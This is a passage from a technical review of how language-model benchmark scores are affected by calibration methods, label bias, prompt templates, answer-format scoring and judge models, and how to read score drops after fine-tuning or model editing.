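*Task Calibration* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports similar failures in zero-shot tests of instruction-tuned models. Contextual calibration lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy on CB from 39.3% to 10.7%. That is six correct items, one more than the model would get by always answering "neutral". PMI lowered Llama-2 7B's accuracy on the same task from 46.4% to 19.6%.

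They also report that Llama-2's score on QQP falls from 53.2% to 25.8% with PMI. This drop is harder to interpret, because always giving the less frequent answer would still get 36.8% accuracy. A shifted threshold alone couldn't push accuracy below that unless the model ranked many pairs in the wrong order, so the 25.8% may reflect a different metric or an error.

Li and colleagues' alternative, task calibration, removes what the model would conclude from either text alone. For a premise p and a hypothesis h, the score is

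P(*y* | p, h) × log[ P(*y* | p, h)² / (P(*y* | p) P(*y* | h)) ]

The correction differs from item to item, so it can change the ranking as well as the threshold. It requires two extra runs of the model per item. On 13 datasets, it improved on the uncalibrated scores of all three models tested, and it raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on CB from 60.7% to 82.1%.

### Labels of unequal length

Contextual calibration can also fail badly when labels have different numbers of tokens. Zhao and colleagues' original version looked only at a label's first token, which can't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative". For a fairer comparison, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extended it to whole labels. These are zero-shot macro-F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

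| Method | AG News | DBPedia | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 58.5 | 36.8 | 30.6 |
| Contextual calibration, whole labels | 10.0 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Normalized contextual calibration | 57.8 | 67.4 | 46.7 |

A model that gave the same answer to every item would score 10.0 on AG News, which has four equally common classes, and 1.0 on DBPedia, which has 14. All five models in the study had exactly these scores, so calibration seems to have caused the failure it was meant to correct.

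Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that long labels have very low probabilities after a content-free input, so dividing by those probabilities overcompensates. If each token of a label is 10% more probable after a real review than after "N/A", division gives a two-token label a score of 1.1², or 1.21, and a 60-token label a score of 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300. In their test with the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* as an extra label, contextual calibration raised the passage's probability from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 0.99.

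Normalized contextual calibration, their remedy, takes the nth root of the probability of an n-token label before dividing:

score(*y*) = P(*y* | *x*)^(1/n) / average of P(*y* | content-free input)^(1/n)

Both labels in the 10% example now get a factor of 1.1. In the test with the passage, the correct label, "very positive", scored highest at 0.81. The method still assumes that the content-free inputs are neutral. It also needs the probability of every label token, but some commercial services return only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

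The length adjustment mattered more than the choice of reference. With five demonstrations, contextual, domain-context, batch and generative calibration (which estimates the bias from inputs the model generates) averaged between 15.4 and 22.2 on the eight datasets without the adjustment and between 62.1 and 65.9 with it. Raw probabilities averaged 54.2.

But normalized contextual calibration lowered the score on two datasets with few classes, AG News (from 83.8 to 78.0) and SST-5 (from 42.3 to 38.2). The demonstrations for both datasets already included every label, so the correction seems to have been unnecessary.

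### Batch calibration and unbalanced classes

Batch calibration avoids artificial inputs altogether. It averages the model's log-probabilities for each label over a batch of M test items and subtracts that average. With two labels, the threshold is the average log-odds:

c = (1/M) Σᵢ s(*x*ᵢ)

The method needs no labels and no extra runs of the model, and Zhou and colleagues report that about ten unlabeled items were enough. With one demonstration per class, it raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy on 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4%. In their zero-shot test, it raised the average by only about one point, from 63.0% to 64.1%, but contextual and domain-context calibration lowered it to around 59%.

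The method's weakness is that the average score depends on the mix of classes as well as on the bias. If most reviews in a batch are positive, the average score for "positive" should be high, but the method removes part of that as bias.

In the invented model with a bias of 3, positive reviews have an average score of 4 and negative ones an average of 2. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is 3, which is the right threshold. If 90% of the reviews are positive, the average rises to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. Using 3.8 as the threshold wrongly rejects 42% of the positive reviews.

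| Share of positive reviews | Accuracy, uncalibrated | Accuracy, threshold at 3 | Accuracy, batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 84% | 84% |
| 70% | 71% | 84% | 78% |
| 90% | 90% | 84% | 62% |

In the last row, the uncalibrated model is the most accurate only because its bias matches the class mix. Batch calibration is still 22 points worse than removing the true constant.

PaLM 2-S's zero-shot results fit this pattern. BoolQ, in the table below, consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

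| Task | Class shares | Uncalibrated | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 50%, 41%, 9% | 85.7% | 67.9% |
| MRPC | 68%, 32% | 69.1% | 65.0% |
| QQP | 63%, 37% | 60.2% | 56.2% |
| BoolQ | 62%, 38% | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| RTE | 53%, 47% | 62.5% | 71.8% |
| SST-2 | 51%, 49% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| MNLI | 35%, 33%, 32% | 45.9% | 53.7% |

Accuracy fell on all four unbalanced tasks and rose on the three balanced ones. Each result comes from a single run, and the uncalibrated MRPC score is close to the 68.4% that a model gets by always answering "yes", so the drop there may not reflect a loss of useful answers. Batch calibration can still help on an unbalanced task. With one demonstration per class, where the model was more biased on CB, it raised accuracy there from 45.7% to 78.2%.

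A few methods can adjust for the class mix if labels are available. Zhou and colleagues multiply the correction by a strength chosen on 128 labeled items per class. This raised accuracy on CB from 75.0% to 83.9% in a one-shot test, but the average over 13 tasks rose by only one percentage point. Adjusting for the class mix is hard without labels. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) acknowledges that its method and earlier ones assume classes are equally common, which is often untrue in practice.

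Calibration can fail even when the classes are balanced. Patel and colleagues tried contextual and batch calibration on their balanced log data, and neither method consistently made the predictions more balanced across zero-shot, few-shot and retrieval-based prompts. One possible reason is that batch calibration centers the average score, which doesn't guarantee equal numbers of each answer, because a few extreme scores can pull the average far from the median.

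### Which biases calibration could repair in diffusion models

In October 2026, Guo and Yuan compared several of these methods on models that had collapsed to giving nearly the same answer to every question. Three of their five models were diffusion language models, which start with blank positions and fill them in over several rounds. The other two, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, write from left to right, as language models usually do.

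The researchers used 20 pairs of label words. Some were natural, such as "positive" and "negative", while others had nothing to do with the task, such as "circle" and "square". Each prompt had the same number of demonstrations for each label. They counted a model as collapsed if it gave at least 80% of the items the same label and its accuracy was 60% or less.

With eight demonstrations and likelihood scoring, 45 of 86 combinations of model and label pair collapsed. Contextual and domain-context calibration each repaired 16 of them, and a variant of PMI repaired 4. Batch calibration restored the balance of answers in all 45 and accuracy in 36. Normalized contextual calibration repaired none of the 15 collapsed cases on which the researchers tried it, so unequal label length was probably not the main cause of the collapses.

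In the 36 cases that regained their accuracy, the model's scores had still separated the two classes, but a constant offset in the scores had lowered accuracy. In the other nine, the corrected scores contained no useful information. However, Guo and Yuan's test items were evenly split between the classes, so batch calibration had the conditions it needs.

Contextual calibration often failed because the measured bias was smaller on content-free inputs than on real ones. For example, if the bias adds 6 to every score on real reviews but only 3 to the score for "N/A", subtracting 3 still leaves nearly every score above 0. For the 38 most severe cases, Guo and Yuan divided the bias on content-free inputs by the average score on real items. Contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 cases with a ratio below 0.55, but four of the five with a ratio of at least 0.8.

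The difference was even larger on AG News, which has four classes. Across various sets of label words, batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed cases, while contextual calibration repaired only 49.

Correcting what the diffusion models wrote was much harder than correcting their scores. Guo and Yuan added the contextual correction to the label scores at each round of writing. This repaired only 4 of 96 cases, although some of the 96 had not collapsed. One model's share of "positive" answers fell from 89% to 51%, but all three models still answered "circle" at least 99% of the time when the labels were "circle" and "square". In another case, the correction raised the invalid-answer rate from 1% to 23%.

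### A corrected score and the model people use

A calibrated score measures a model together with a correction, but people who use a chatbot get only the model. If the model calls every review positive, it doesn't help them that a different threshold would give 84% accuracy. Batch calibration is even further from ordinary use, because the answer for one review depends on the other reviews in the test. Guo and Yuan therefore treat it as a way to locate a bias rather than as a practical fix.

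The objection holds when an evaluator wants to know how often a chatbot answers correctly, which requires scoring the answers it actually writes. But a benchmark score is often used as evidence of what a model can distinguish, and calibration is well justified for that purpose. Moving the threshold can't help a model that doesn't distinguish the classes, so a calibrated accuracy well above 50% on a balanced two-class test must come from the model scoring the two classes of reviews differently.

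The uncalibrated score also depends on arbitrary choices, namely the threshold of 0 and the label words. Replacing "positive" with "good" can shift all the scores relative to that threshold without changing the model.

Some users do get calibrated predictions. A company that sorts customer messages with a language model can run its prompt once with "N/A" in place of a message, store the label probabilities and use them to correct the predictions for every message. The calibrated score is then a better measure of the product's performance than the raw score. Batch calibration can work the same way with a stored sample of past messages, as long as the classes are about equally common.

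This defense supports high calibrated scores much more than low ones. GPT-3's RTE score didn't change under contextual calibration but rose by 8 points under PMI, and PaLM 2-S lost 24 points on QNLI because "N/A" was a bad reference. If calibration fails to raise a score, the model may lack the ability, or the method may have estimated the wrong constant. In a two-class task, the AUC of the uncorrected scores can help distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on the constant.

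## How templates and answer options change scores and rankings

Calibration corrects a model's scores under one template, but another template with the same meaning can produce a different bias and a different score. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how large the difference can be. This study and the two described after it used models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures may not apply to current models.

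Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar that generates prompt formats. A format consists of fields, such as one for the passage and one for the answer. Each field has a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors and differ only in separators, spacing, capitalization or numbering style.

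For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the researchers drew 10 equivalent formats at random, keeping the demonstrations and their order fixed. They used likelihood scoring. The spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats had a median of 7.5 points across the models, with one or five demonstrations, and reached 76 points for Llama-2-13B. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning didn't eliminate it.

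Tiny edits to a prompt could change accuracy a lot. On a task with four types of stereotype as labels, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The lower score is far below the 25% expected from guessing, but a model could get it by always giving the label of a rare class. The colons may therefore have changed the label bias more than the model's understanding of the passages.

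There was no obvious way to search for a good format. When the researchers changed one element of a format and then another, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as expected by chance.

How well a format worked for one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked for another, so using the same format for every model doesn't make a comparison fair. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

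### Rankings that depend on the wording

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions instead. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases and a human annotator removed the faulty ones, leaving an average of 175 to 240 per task. Up to 16 instruction-tuned models then answered 100 items with each paraphrase.

To measure how well the paraphrases agreed on the ranking of the models, the researchers used Kendall's W. If m paraphrases each rank n models, and Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks,

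W = 12 Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)]

Kendall's W measures how closely model rankings agree across paraphrases of an instruction. It is 1 if every paraphrase produces the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks from the LMENTRY benchmark, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. On one of the BIG-bench tasks, T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by an average of 28% but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

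The T0pp example comes from the pair of paraphrases that disagreed most, out of roughly 15,000 possible pairs, so W better reflects the typical case. Unreadable answers may also have contributed to the disagreement, since rankings agreed better on BIG-bench Hard, where the prompts included an example of the answer format, than on LMENTRY. However, the tasks and the set of models also differed.

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) used SST-2 and three other classification datasets in *Mind Your Format*. They combined different input labels, output phrases and separators into 216 possible templates for SST-2 and tested random samples of them. These are the average SST-2 accuracies with two demonstrations, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

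| Model | One template | One template, contextual calibration | Five templates averaged, no calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 79% ± 17 | 88% ± 9 | 85% ± 9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83% ± 14 | 88% ± 13 | 95% ± 1 |
| Falcon 7B | 77% ± 16 | 79% ± 15 | 81% ± 0 |
| Falcon 40B | 79% ± 17 | 87% ± 13 | 93% ± 1 |

Calibration raised the averages but left most of the variation in three of the four models. Averaging the label probabilities over five templates worked better for the two largest models. Under the threshold-shift model, the likely reason is that averaging cancels part of the bias when some templates push a language model toward "positive" and others toward "negative".

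Voronov and colleagues also listed the 10 best of 30 templates for each model. For most pairs of models, fewer than half of the templates that appeared on at least one list appeared on both. This is a demanding standard, because two lists would need at least seven templates in common to exceed half, and two random lists would share only about three. The best templates therefore transferred poorly between models, but they may still have transferred better than chance.

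### Scoring the letter or the answer text

Evaluators using multiple-choice benchmarks must also decide what the model has to predict. In one example from *OLMES*, by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), the question is what Earth's core is mostly made of. In the letter format, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as options A to D, and the scorer compares the probabilities of the four letters. In the answer-text format (also called cloze), the prompt contains only the question, and the scorer compares the probabilities of the words "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz".

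In the letter format, a model that can identify iron as the answer must also match it to the letter B and predict that letter instead of the word. This is an unusual way to continue a text, and small base models often can't do it. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The eight weakest scored close to random guessing when scored on letters, but above it when scored on the answer text.

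OLMo-7B-0424 learned to answer by letter partway through training. Its MMLU score in the letter format stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its answer-text score was already well above chance by then. The letter score alone would have made it look as if the model knew nothing and then suddenly learned a lot.

The answer-text format understates the ability of strong models. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with answer text. The answer-text prompt doesn't list the options, so the model can't compare them, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense. Differences in length and wording between the options also affect the scores, as they do for label words.

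*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) distinguishes token bias, a preference for a particular option letter, from position bias, a preference for a particular place in the list. If the options are labeled D, C, B and A from top to bottom, a model with a token bias toward A will favor the last option, while a model with a position bias toward the first option will still favor the first. Token bias was the main source of bias in the models tested, and position bias varied more between models and tasks. The paper's correction, PriDe, estimates how strongly a model prefers each letter and removes that preference from its predictions. Like batch calibration, it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

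### Three MMLU scores for the same model

Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, than in Meta's own paper. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, compared three programs for scoring MMLU. All three used five demonstrations and nearly the same prompt, but they scored the answer differently:

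- The original program, from the creators of MMLU, compared the probabilities of the four letters.
- HELM, from Stanford, took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and marked it wrong unless it was the correct letter.
- The Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of complete answers, each made up of the letter and the answer text.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
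|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B scored highest with the first two programs, but Falcon-40B scored highest with the Harness. The two weakest models in the table scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when only the letter counted, and at least 33% when the answer text counted too. They could probably pick out some correct answers by their text but not by letter alone.

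The scoring rule alone can't explain the small differences between the original program and HELM. A letter that is more probable than every other token in the vocabulary is also more probable than the other three letters, so on identical prompts HELM's score could never be higher than the original's. Yet Falcon-7B scored 2.4 points higher with HELM. The prompts differed slightly, since HELM put "Question:" before each question, and the programs may also have averaged the 57 subjects differently.

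EleutherAI's contributors later changed the Harness to match the original program. But "MMLU score" remained ambiguous. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that model developers were still publishing scores from non-standard prompts, which made comparisons difficult.

### What OLMES standardizes

Gu and colleagues found the same problem with ARC-Challenge. On one leaderboard, which used answer text, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored about the same, at 59.4% and 60.2%. With answer letters instead of answer text, they scored 67.3% and 79.3%.

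OLMES, a proposed evaluation standard, covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It specifies the exact prompt, the test items, five hand-picked demonstrations with a balanced mix of labels, and the adjustment for answer length or prior probability on each benchmark. The evaluator runs every model in both the letter and answer-text formats and reports the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a later family of open models, follows this rule.

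Taking the better of the two formats' scores lets evaluators compare a small base model with a large one without penalizing either for the format. It also gives luck two chances to raise each model's reported score, but the effect is small. If a model guesses independently in both formats on 1,000 four-option questions, the higher score will average about 0.8 points above chance, far less than the 25-point difference between formats for Llama 3 70B.

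A fixed prompt makes a score reproducible but doesn't remove label bias. Gu and colleagues considered correcting for a model's preference between "yes" and "no" on BoolQ, but decided against it because they think a model should be able to produce such common words without help.

### The case that scoring creates the sensitivity

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested four open and three commercial instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates each. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the open models both by likelihood and by having a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written answer matched the correct one.

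On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was only 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 with the judge, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so 0.017 is more likely.)

Rankings became more stable too. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the same four open models:

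| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

At a correlation of 0.50, model rankings still differ a lot between templates. Including the three commercial models raises the GPQA correlation to 0.90, presumably because they are much stronger than the open models and rank above them with any template.

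Hua and colleagues also had three people check 600 answers per benchmark. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, their majority verdict agreed almost perfectly with the judge, so the stability wasn't caused by errors in the judge's scoring. The stability also appeared in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023, which had a standard deviation of 0.141 with conventional scoring and 0.018 with the judge.

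This is strong evidence that written answers can be stable when likelihood scores are not. It is weaker evidence that the judge caused the difference, because the comparison changes both the scorer and whether the model writes an answer.

This is a serious problem because five of the 12 templates ask the model to put words such as "I have chosen option" before its choice. If the scorer compares the letters immediately after the prompt, it does so before the point where the model would give its choice, as also happens when a chat model opens with "Sure". A program that extracted the choice from the written answer might have found the same stability as the judge.

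The open-ended benchmarks provide a cleaner comparison, since the models wrote their answers in both conditions. On MATH, where the conventional program recognizes equivalent expressions, rankings were equally stable with the program and the judge, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for each. On NarrativeQA, where the conventional method counts matching words, rankings were less stable with that method (0.59) than with the judge (0.87).

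A model's average accuracy can also stay nearly the same across templates while its answers to individual questions change. Human annotators judged Gemma 2 either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 86% of ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of GPQA questions. On the other 48%, correctness depended on the template. Average accuracy barely changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

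Poor answer extraction also can't explain all of Sclar and colleagues' results. When they counted an output as correct only if it began with the expected answer, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When they instead compared the likelihoods of the answer options, which requires no extraction, 11% still did.

### Sensitivity in newer models

Some newer models score almost the same across different prompts. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another prescribed a detailed method, and a third asked for only the letter. Across these prompts, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference either.

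High scores don't fully explain this stability across prompts, because a bad prompt could still have lowered them. A 7-billion-parameter model also stayed between 56.6% and 57.9%, although its results were too variable to establish that the prompts were equivalent. On a smaller test of 77 questions, an 8-billion-parameter model seemed to improve from 53.2% to 70.1% with the letter-only prompt. The improvement disappeared on the larger set, so some apparent prompt sensitivity is noise from small tests.

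Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found more sensitivity in *Brittlebench*, which changes the prompt in more ways. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the worst variant of each type. It covers six multiple-choice benchmarks run without demonstrations.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra symbols or spaces around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
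|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paraphrase column mostly supports Hua and colleagues, except for GPT-5. The typos test something different, since they damage the text the model has to read. The clearest evidence of remaining template sensitivity is in the second column, where added symbols and spaces lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 20 points. The models had to respond with a letter, so some of that drop could come from answers in the wrong form.

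A single change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. However, Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of a prompt from random variation between runs.

GPT-5 was stable in Ku's tests but less stable in *Brittlebench*, where it did very little reasoning before answering. Reasoning may make a model less dependent on the template, but the two studies also used different questions and prompt changes.

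Two other studies from 2026 found fairly stable rankings. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, removing parts of the instructions left the ranking of seven models almost unchanged (Kendall's W = 0.952). But the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and a prompt can't easily reverse such large differences in ability. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* tested recent open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. Shuffling the answer options on one benchmark reduced the prompt's effect on rankings but didn't eliminate it.

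In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for sensitivity that doesn't show up in the final answer. They masked different combinations of words in a question and its options, then calculated how much each combination contributed to the log-odds of the correct answer. They repeated this with templates that differed only in details such as capitalization and separators. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important contributions reversed direction or changed by at least a factor of two.

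Across 50 open models, this internal sensitivity was lower in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. Adding demonstrations to the prompt also reduced it, and for most models the first demonstration produced the largest drop. Models with lower internal sensitivity gave more consistent answers across templates. Zero-shot scores therefore probably depend more on the template than few-shot scores do, which could explain part of the gap between them.

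### When the judge has a label bias

A judge is also a language model choosing between labels, here "Yes" for a correct answer and "No" for an incorrect one. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether demonstrations bias that choice. Llama 3.1 8B judged the same 200 answers to questions about videos several times, and only the four demonstrations in its prompt changed.

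On one dataset, human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted about 55% with balanced demonstrations and 58% when three of the four were labeled "No". When three of the four were labeled "Yes", it accepted 86%. On a second dataset, where annotators accepted 63.5%, the same "Yes"-heavy prompt raised the judge's acceptance rate to 83%.

Only one set of demonstrations was "Yes"-heavy, and it also contained a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even with balanced demonstrations, the judge made about 70 to 80 errors on the 200 answers in the first dataset.

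A judge this lenient would make almost any model look insensitive to the template. With the "Yes"-heavy prompt, it accepted 94% of the correct answers in the first dataset and 76% of the incorrect ones. If those rates stayed the same, a model whose true accuracy fell from 90% to 50% would see its measured accuracy fall only from 92% to 85%. Low variation in a judge's scores is therefore convincing only if people have checked its verdicts, as they did for Hua and colleagues. Their judge was also a different model, and its published prompt for multiple-choice questions contained no demonstrations.

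Studies disagree about prompt sensitivity partly because they cover different settings. Sclar and colleagues and Voronov and colleagues mostly used likelihood scoring with demonstrations, often on base models. Hua and colleagues' main evidence comes from the written answers of instruction-tuned models, and none of their six benchmarks is a GLUE-style task with fixed label words. On SST-2, a judge could recover answers that a simple program can't read, but it couldn't undo label bias caused by a template.

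## Telling lost ability from a changed answering habit after a model is modified

Modifying a model can affect its scores in the same way as changing the template. Researchers often run GLUE or similar tasks before and after they fine-tune a model, edit facts stored in it, remove knowledge from it or compress it. They usually conclude that the model kept its general ability if the scores hold steady, and that the modification damaged that ability if they fall.

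Modifying a model can change its label bias even when the prompt stays the same. The new weights can make "negative" more probable after every review, or make the model continue with a sentence instead of a label. Either change can sharply lower a zero-shot score even if the model still distinguishes good reviews from bad ones. Few-shot scores may hardly move, because the demonstrations still show the label words and the layout.

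### A 45-point drop that disappeared with demonstrations

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, fine-tuned language models on 2,000 short passages of fiction until the models predicted them almost perfectly. They wanted to make the models' writing less repetitive, and it worked. They then ran GLUE zero-shot and with one to four demonstrations. These are the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

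| Task | Zero-shot, before → after | Few-shot, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 84.7% → 39.3% | 89.8% → 90.4% |
| QQP | 58.9% → 27.1% | 80.6% → 75.6% |
| QNLI | 71.0% → 42.0% | 57.9% → 54.8% |
| MRPC | 67.9% → 64.2% | 68.4% → 70.3% |
| MNLI | 0.0% → 0.4% | 64.9% → 57.0% |
| RTE | 0.0% → 64.6% | 59.9% → 69.0% |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 0.215 → 0.240 | 0.538 → 0.297 |

SST-2 is a clear example of a zero-shot score collapsing while the few-shot score holds. Label bias alone is an unlikely cause, because a model that always answered "negative" would still score 49.08%. Unreadable answers are a more likely cause, since the scores of 0.0% on RTE and MNLI suggest that the scorer didn't restrict the model to the allowed labels. If at least half of the readable answers on SST-2 were right, at least 21% of all answers were unreadable. If the readable answers were right as often as before,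 about 54% were unreadable. Carlsson and colleagues don't report label counts or invalid-answer rates, so this explanation is an inference.

On RTE, the same fine-tuning raised the zero-shot score from 0.0% to 64.6%. Fiction is unlikely to have taught the model logical inference, and the model had already scored 59.9% with demonstrations before the fine-tuning. Most of the gain probably came from the model giving answers in a form the scorer could read.

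CoLA shows the opposite pattern to SST-2. The few-shot score fell by almost half while the zero-shot score rose slightly, so an evaluator who ran only zero-shot tests would have missed the loss.

Some of the stable few-shot scores are weak evidence of ability. A model that always answers "yes" on MRPC gets 68.4% accuracy and an F1 of 0.812, which are exactly Llama's original few-shot scores. DeepSeek 7B, another model in the study, had the same two scores before fine-tuning.

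Carlsson and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning had very little effect on most tests. The few-shot results mostly support this, but the zero-shot results moved by as much as 65 points. On MMLU, which they scored by likelihood, Llama lost 6.5 points zero-shot and 6.4 points with five demonstrations. Unreadable answers can't explain these drops, so a modest loss of ability is more plausible there.

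### What model-editing papers measure

Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights to replace a fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive. Thousands of edits may together damage the model more widely, so researchers track benchmark scores as the edits accumulate. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes this tracking as common practice, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) measures F1 on five GLUE tasks over up to 30,000 edits.

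F1 makes these results harder to interpret. For CoLA, *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* replaces the Matthews correlation with F1 to keep all tasks on one scale. If "acceptable" is the positive class, a model that always answers "acceptable" scores 0.82, and one that always answers "unacceptable" scores 0. A model that switched from always answering "acceptable" to always answering "unacceptable" would seem to have lost a strong ability, although its Matthews correlation would be 0 both times.

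*Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B's scores on GLUE-based tasks fell to 0 after about 1,000 to 2,000 edits with ROME and MEMIT, two widely used editing methods. The model may have lost the ability to do these tasks, but it could also score 0 by giving answers that the scoring program can't parse or, if the metric was F1, by always answering "no".

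AlphaEdit, a later method, tries to prevent such damage mathematically. Let W be the weight matrix to edit, and let the columns of K₀ be the layer's inputs for a sample of facts to preserve. AlphaEdit multiplies each update Δ by a projection P chosen so that PK₀ = 0. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer's output for those facts stays the same. The guarantee covers only the sampled inputs.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made up to 10,000 edits and tested the models after every 1,000, using only zero-shot prompts. Llama 3 8B's F1 on BoolQ started above 0.8, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. With "yes" as the positive class, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of about 0.77, and always answering "no" gives 0. So a change in the favored answer could account for most of the drop.

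The same model's F1 on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1. If this F1 is averaged over the four answer letters, a model that always chose the same letter would score 0.1. That could result from a strong bias or from a complete loss of ability.

GPT2-XL's BoolQ score fell during the first 1,000 to 2,000 edits, then returned almost to its starting level as editing continued. More edits to unrelated facts are unlikely to have restored lost reading comprehension, so a temporary change in answering habits is the better explanation. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether other prompts would recover the losses.

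They also found that AlphaEdit's text-generation code may mishandle the longer prompts in a batch. Replacing the code seemed to fix the unedited models' output, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. Yet after 2,000 edits, those models gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in about 99% of cases. Likelihood scoring can therefore miss damage that a user would notice immediately.

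Other editing studies included demonstrations in their prompts. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) did so to raise the models' starting scores enough for a meaningful comparison. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) used few-shot prompts because its base models couldn't answer correctly without examples. It tested the models on four GLUE tasks, with a balanced set of 200 items for each.

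In their tests, the few-shot scores fell too. As they edited GPT-J with ROME, its scores declined gradually, then collapsed after a single edit. The collapse came anywhere from about 100 to 1,000 edits in. Edits that triggered it moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. At that point the model also lost most of the facts from earlier edits, and new edits began to fail. The demonstrations had already supplied the label words and layout, so the drop looks like lost ability.

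*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also reports falling few-shot scores on MMLU, GSM8K and other benchmarks. After 10,000 edits, the models responded to any input with an empty string or random characters. Li and colleagues conclude that the edits had completely disrupted the models' knowledge, which may be true, but an invalid-answer rate of 100% shows only that the models could no longer write answers. Label probabilities could have shown whether the models still ranked the right answers first.

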